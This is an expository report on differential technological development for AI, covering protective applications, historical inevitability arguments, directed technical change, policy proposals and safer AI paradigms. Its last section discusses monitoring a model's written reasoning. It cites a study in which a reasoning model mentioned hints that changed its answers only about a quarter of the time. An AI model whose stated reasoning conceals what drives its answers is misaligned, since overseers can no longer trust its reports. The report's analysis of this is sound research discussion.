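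In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses the objection that steering technology is futile because somebody will eventually build whatever can be built. He calls a version of this idea the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. *Differential technological development*, a forum post that collects writing on the subject, quotes his reply that even if the conjecture is true, it still matters when a technology appears, who develops it and in what circumstances. Bostrom also notes that scientists often say cutting a field's funding is futile because others will do the same work anyway, but almost never say that increasing it is futile.

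Speeding up all technology equally would not have the same effect. The post quotes Paul Christiano, who imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People would have a better century, but in the long run the same things would just happen 100 years sooner. In this report's terms, that is a lead of 100 years with a selectivity of zero.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the idea for governments and research funders. They distinguish three kinds of technology that can reduce the risks from another technology. The table adds examples for coal power and AI.

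| Kind | What it does | Coal power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | modifies the risky technology | carbon capture | safeguards that block requests for exploits |
| Defensive | reduces the harm without modifying it | sea walls | tools that find and fix software flaws |
| Substitute | provides similar benefits with less risk | solar panels | a system that answers questions instead of acting by itself |

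Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach can be used only if people can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and can change its timing relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible. They later revised the abstract to describe the approach as one lens among several rather than a substitute for broader governance, and they renamed the approach in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

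### The argument applied to AI

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply this reasoning to uses of AI. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. Some AI applications reduce the risks that other AI capabilities create.
2. People can make those applications arrive earlier than they otherwise would.
3. A lead of months can change which capability comes first, or how well prepared people are when a dangerous one arrives.
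4. The work speeds up dangerous capabilities by much less than protective ones.

Critics have challenged each of them.

### Which applications are protective?

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) doubts that anyone can sort technologies reliably enough for the first premise. He gives five examples:

- The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can deter a war, but it also lets one country devastate another.
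- A missile shield protects the country that has it, but it may also make that country more willing to strike first.
- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or give companies and governments a way to control them.
- Vaccines save lives, but an army that has vaccinated its own soldiers could spread the disease among its enemies.
- Geoengineering could limit global warming or disrupt the Indian monsoon.

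Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective on balance, but he worries that some well-informed people call a technology obviously defensive while others call the same technology obviously offensive. Opinions also change over time. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers, and he put surveillance on the same list. Nielsen suspects that few people would now describe work on superintelligence that way.

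The applications Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt favour have similar problems. The two acknowledge that coordination tools could help a small group take power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others.

In the chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, argues that people can often anticipate a technology's effects when the risk follows from its defining features, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. One of his examples is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers know that a large quantum computer could break most of today's codes, and the new codes address that problem directly. But prediction can fail badly. Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on radar reflections because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to design stealth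 aircraft.

Sandberg expects the approach to work best when a protective technology acts directly on a problem, and worst for general-purpose technologies with many indirect effects. A program that repairs a security flaw is therefore more clearly protective than a forecasting system, which helps only if someone uses it to make a better decision.

Asking who gets an application first may work better than classifying the application. Mythos Preview's cyber skills were equally useful for attack and defence, but Anthropic gave defenders access before the public. Bostrom's original wording allows for this, since he wanted defences deployed before offensive capabilities reached "many independent powers". But the company that controls access then has to choose the right defenders, and people who distrust its choices may not consider the arrangement protective. Nielsen raises a related concern that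 the whole approach shifts power towards people who develop technology.

### Room to speed things up

Research programmes have sometimes brought a technology forward by many years. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme accelerated nuclear weapons and Moon landings by a decade or more. However, he calls them bad examples, because both used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race.

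Solar power is a better precedent. Funders supported it for decades before it could compete with fossil fuels, and its price fell by about 20% each time the total number of panels shipped doubled. After *n* doublings, the price is:

price = starting price × 0.8ⁿ

Ten doublings of shipments, a roughly thousandfold increase, reduce the price by 89%. Early subsidies could have a lasting effect because later manufacturers built on what earlier ones had learned.

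Much of the work on AI applications doesn't accumulate like this. As Forethought notes in its appendix, deep learning made earlier machine translation tools obsolete. A company that adjusts its scaffolding to one model may have to start again with the next. Forethought therefore favours high-quality datasets, which later models can also use, and work that is slow to automate, such as biological experiments. It also recommends applications with little commercial appeal, which would include long-term forecasting, because a charity working on them is less likely to duplicate what a company would have done anyway.

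Markets may also respond slowly. Forethought suggests that investors might take a year or two to offset a charity's spending, for example by moving their own money elsewhere. That could be enough time if the application is needed at a particular moment, but nobody knows in advance when that will be.

It may also be easier to speed a technology up than to slow it down, since one willing funder is enough to start a project, while a delay can fail if one developer refuses to cooperate. If each of *n* organisations independently has a chance *p* of acting, the chance that at least one acts is:

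chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 20 funders each have a 10% chance of supporting a protective project, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. The same calculation gives an 88% chance that an agreement to wait will fail if any of 20 developers can break it and each has a 10% chance of doing so. These figures are only illustrative because they assume independent decisions, whereas real organisations influence one another.

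The same arithmetic makes misclassification more dangerous. If a harmful project seems protective, and each of the 20 funders has a 10% chance of missing the danger, the project will probably still find a funder. Sandberg discusses this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, and recommends that organisations share their assessments. Funders who share assessments have to take one another's objections seriously, so they lose some of the freedom that made acceleration easy.

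### What a lead of months can change

Bringing a protective application forward changes which arrives first only if the dangerous capability would otherwise have come earlier, and by less than the time gained. Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous capability could arrive anywhere from 24 months before the protective application to 24 months after it, with every gap equally likely. Bringing the protective application forward by six months would then change the order in 12.5% of cases (6/48), and bringing it forward by 12 months would do so in 25%.

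A funder can improve these odds by looking for close races between attackers and defenders. If attackers are certain to be two years ahead, a six-month speedup will not put the defenders in front, although it will shorten the period in which they are unprotected. If the protective application is already ahead, another six months may still matter, because people can use the time to build on it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt likewise say that the order of capabilities isn't all that matters.

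Whether protection comes first depends on when people start using each capability, not when a developer first demonstrates it. A criminal can adopt a new hacking tool in an afternoon, while a government agency may take a year to approve a defensive one. Delay matters for encryption, for example, because a spy can record messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists. Quantum-resistant encryption protects only the messages sent after people switch to it.

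Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore count better interfaces, trusted brands and preparing institutions to adopt new tools among the ways to accelerate an application. Such work may be more selective than training a model, since helping a health ministry use an outbreak-detection system does not improve the model's other skills. It may also become more important as AI progresses faster, because laboratories can release models more often even if ministries cannot approve them any sooner.

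Some results of a short lead in AI last after the lead is gone. AlphaProof's proofs are an example, and so is a repaired security flaw, which stays repaired after attackers have equally good models. But a better forecast of next month's oil price loses nearly all its value when the month ends.

### Spillover into general AI progress

Some people worry that all work on AI applications brings powerful AI closer, leaving less time to prepare for it. Forethought thinks this depends on the application. Automated negotiation, for example, is peripheral to AI research. Success there might attract investment to AI in general, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work, and Forethought expects the net effect on the pace of progress to be very small. Automated research is different because progress in one field may help automate others, including AI research.

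Suppose one project brings a protective application forward by six months and all other AI capabilities by one week. The application's users gain almost six months relative to attackers, while legislators and safety researchers lose a week of preparation. A second project, on automated safety research, also brings its target forward by six months but brings other capabilities forward by four. Safety research gains only two months relative to other capabilities, and everyone else loses four months of preparation. The second project could still be worthwhile if safety research were the main thing missing, but not if people mainly needed time to pass laws or build institutions.

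Forethought concludes that people have to weigh the benefit of getting the application sooner against the benefit of delaying AI generally. It gives no single answer because people disagree about how bad it would be for AI to arrive earlier. The reinforcement learning experiments described earlier suggest that this tradeoff is a serious problem for automated safety research. Such research relies heavily on mathematics and programming, and training a model in these subjects can improve many of its other skills.

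In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, cites OpenAI as evidence that people can accelerate a technology before it becomes profitable. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim that advanced AI should benefit humanity, and its release of ChatGPT set off an investment boom across the industry. Its history is also a warning that a group can accelerate a technology without controlling what the acceleration leads to.

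### Is the order already fixed?

A more fundamental objection is that people cannot much change the order in which technologies are developed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job there.

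Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Barnett and colleagues conclude that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist.

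These examples suggest that losing one inventor would have delayed each technology very little, but they are weaker evidence that the order of inventions is fixed. Even if prerequisites determine the date of every invention to within a year, two inventions due in the same year can still arrive in either order. AI tools for attack and defence often depend on the same general model, so their prerequisites are nearly identical. Drago similarly says that cyberattack technology doesn't have to come before cyberdefence.

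Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. They consider this delay short, but it matters in the debate over protective AI because it is longer than the lead that the specialised systems for mathematics, programming contests and forecasting had over general models, which was a year or less.

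Drago also offers historical counterexamples. People in ancient Mesoamerica made wheeled toys but no carts, and Europeans lost the recipe for Roman concrete for well over a thousand years. These cases show that people can leave a useful technology unused for a long time. They may be weak evidence about AI companies, which watch one another closely and can copy a successful method within months.

Renewable energy is a more relevant example, because governments deliberately supported it in a competitive world economy. Barnett and colleagues would probably reply that energy sources can replace one another. They say governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were available, but could not stop nuclear weapons from spreading, because nothing else was nearly as powerful. They treat human cloning as inconclusive, since even successful cloning would take decades to give a country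 any advantage.

This distinction concerns whether people can do without a technology, whereas differential development only requires changing when technologies arrive. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use. Their argument is therefore stronger against a permanent ban on autonomous agents than against an attempt to have a defensive tool ready six months earlier.

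Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are largely philosophical disagreements over the history of technological change. That seems right about claims covering centuries, since historians can find examples to support either side. Claims about months are easier to test, at least when the same kind of contest takes place every year.

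### How incentives redirect research

Economists have a theory of how policy affects the direction of invention. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) assumes that researchers pursue the most profitable innovations. The two main forces that make an invention more profitable are a larger market and a higher price for the goods it helps to produce.

Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, added the assumption that researchers build on the existing technology in their own field. This gives the more advanced field an advantage that grows over time.

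Suppose dirty energy technology has a quality of 100 and clean technology a quality of 50. A year's research raises the quality of either by 20%, and a company's profit from the research is proportional to the points gained. Research adds 20 points to dirty technology but only 10 to clean technology, so all the researchers choose dirty. If a government more than doubles the profit from clean research, they switch.

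| Situation | Dirty quality | Clean quality | Gain from dirty research | Gain from clean research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| After four years of the subsidy | 100 | 103.7 | 20 | 20.7 |
| After four years without it | 207.4 | 50 | 41.5 | 10 |

After four years of subsidy, clean research pays better than dirty research without support, so the government can end the subsidy and researchers will stay. If the government starts four years later, clean technology needs eight years of subsidy to overtake, and the subsidy has to be about twice as generous. In their full model, Acemoglu and colleagues also conclude that temporary support can be enough and that delay is costly. Aghion and colleagues later found evidence for the mechanism in the car industry, where companies facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology.

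The conclusion that temporary support is enough depends on the two products being close substitutes. Clean electricity can replace dirty electricity, but a better vaccine is not a substitute for a pathogen to someone who wants to design one. A temporary subsidy can therefore give vaccines a lead without reducing the incentive to develop the dangerous technology.

When people need two products together, the price effect can draw researchers to the one that has fallen behind. As AI makes cyberattacks easier, companies will pay more for defences even without a subsidy. Drago calls this a countermarket and thinks people will pay for tools that keep them competitive with automated workers. But demand may come too late, because many customers buy protection only after an attack.

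The theory better fits the choice Barnett and colleagues write about, between autonomous agents and tools that assist workers, because employers can often substitute one for the other. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask when a government should favour inventions that increase the demand for labour. They find that the case is stronger when the government has no efficient way to compensate workers who lose out. As technology reduces the value of labour, steering at first becomes more useful, but beyond some point redistributing income works better.

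Neither theory shows that a government can identify the right AI project. Carbon emissions are easy to measure and tax, but there is no agreed measure of how protective a model is. A company could present ordinary AI development as safety work to collect a subsidy.

### Four proposals

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest perhaps 30% of people who work on existential risk should already focus on accelerating protective applications. They prefer acceleration to restriction partly because it needs less agreement, and Forethought's appendix adds that acceleration creates fewer enemies. Most people will accept a better outbreak detector even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

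Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes combining acceleration with restrictions. Some plans for an international AI project would give it a monopoly on all training above a certain amount of compute. This proposal would limit the monopoly to large training runs that aim to produce AI that can substantially automate AI research or chip design, or that can create catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes.

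AI research is singled out because automating it could make every other capability advance extremely fast. Governments would then have little time to respond, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. Meanwhile, governments would pay for what the note calls "artificial wisdom", which includes forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and help with negotiating agreements. They could award grants and prizes or make advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that meets a stated standard.

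A reader of the note objected that it would be hard to define AI that can do AI research. The note answers that laws against financial fraud work without listing every possible fraud, and that only a few companies could afford such training runs. Inspectors could test models at intervals during training or work inside the companies. But fraud usually involves deception, whereas a company could improve a model's programming skills for ordinary customers and make it better at AI research as a side effect. Anthropic's claim to have separated these skills in Mythos 5.2 is encouraging but unconfirmed.

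The compute threshold would also become less effective over time. Nielsen points out that within a few years, small teams with limited resources can often outperform today's leading systems. The note itself warns that outsiders might fine-tune a permitted model until it has prohibited capabilities. Limits on large training runs are therefore more likely to delay a capability than to prevent it permanently.

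Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more concerned about who would control protective technology. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things. He favours technologies that protect people without requiring an authority to decide who is dangerous, such as clean indoor air, secure software and open systems for checking claims. An international monopoly on dangerous AI would be hard to reconcile with this aim. But in a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

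The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes specific projects instead of a general principle. Its 2025 collection *The Launch Sequence* includes the Great Refactor, a plan to use AI to translate widely used open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The plan fits Sandberg's conditions well because it directly addresses a known weakness, programmers can test the result, and the translated code remains useful after the AI that wrote it is obsolete. Attackers can also learn from the translation models, but they can't use the translated code to recreate the errors that translation removed.

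| Proposal | What it would speed up | What it would restrict | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's agenda | applications that reduce existential risk | nothing | researchers, startups, charities |
| Forethought's international note | "artificial wisdom" | AI that can automate AI research or create catastrophic technologies | governments |
| Buterin's d/acc | defences that need little central control | compute, in an emergency | developers and funders, with governments in an emergency |
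| *The Launch Sequence* | specific science and security projects | nothing | mainly government and philanthropic funders |

These proposals could support one another, since a charity could fund code translation while governments supervise the largest training runs. They conflict more over who should have powerful protective tools. According to Forethought's note, some tools, such as AI that finds mutually beneficial treaties, are likely to do good even if a rival country has them. That is less likely for a tool that finds security flaws.

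### Choosing how to build AI

Forethought also describes differential paradigm development, which means helping safer general approaches to building AI succeed. Two examples of such paradigms are training one network to act from start to finish and putting scaffolding around a language model. The aim is to favor paradigms with properties that make any application safer, such as reasoning that people can read.

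The generality of architectures is an advantage for this purpose. In a footnote, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt exclude most architectures as a way to favour one application, but an architecture that makes reasoning easier to inspect can help with many applications at once. A monitor can read the intermediate steps that a language model writes out. The Tiny Recursive Model for grid puzzles instead stores its intermediate results as lists of numbers, which are much harder to interpret. If developers used this method in general models because it was more efficient, they could lose a useful safety check across all those models' applications.

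The reasoning a model writes down does not always show how it reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave reasoning models test questions with hints about the answers and checked whether the models mentioned using the hints. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned it only about 25% of the time. A paradigm that makes models write down more of their reasoning is therefore safer only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what determines their answers.

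Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a larger change: a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system could help scientists or act as a guardrail by estimating the risk of an action that another AI system proposes.

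The estimate would take account of uncertainty about which theory is right:

risk = Σ (probability of the theory) × (chance of harm if the theory is true)

Suppose the system gives one theory a probability of 90% and another 10%. An action has a 1% chance of causing harm under the first theory and a 60% chance under the second. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 6.9%. If operators block any action with a risk above 5%, they will block this one, even though its risk is only 1% under the more likely theory.

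A Scientist AI could still have dangerous uses. Someone could make the predictor part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and connecting its answers to a program that carries them out. Its advice on biology could also help a person build a weapon, so its developers would have to limit access.

Commercial competition may be a bigger obstacle. Barnett and colleagues expect autonomous agents to win because employers can run thousands of them without a person supervising each one. Forethought accepts that some paradigms may be hard to resist and that competing with wealthy companies could be very expensive. It also warns that promoting a paradigm may speed up AI as a whole more than promoting an application would.

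But paradigms are closer substitutes than vaccines and pathogens are, so temporary support is more likely to have a lasting effect. If a safer design becomes nearly as useful as the leading one, its users will build tools and collect data for it, which can attract further research without a subsidy. Forethought therefore suggests giving promising paradigms enough early investment for a serious trial, rather than continuing to fund those that have had a fair chance and failed. Funders could also create tests for properties such as honesty, or governments could tax less transparent designs. A tax would give companies a reason to accept slightly worse performance in exchange for transparency, but it would first require an adequate way to measure transparency.
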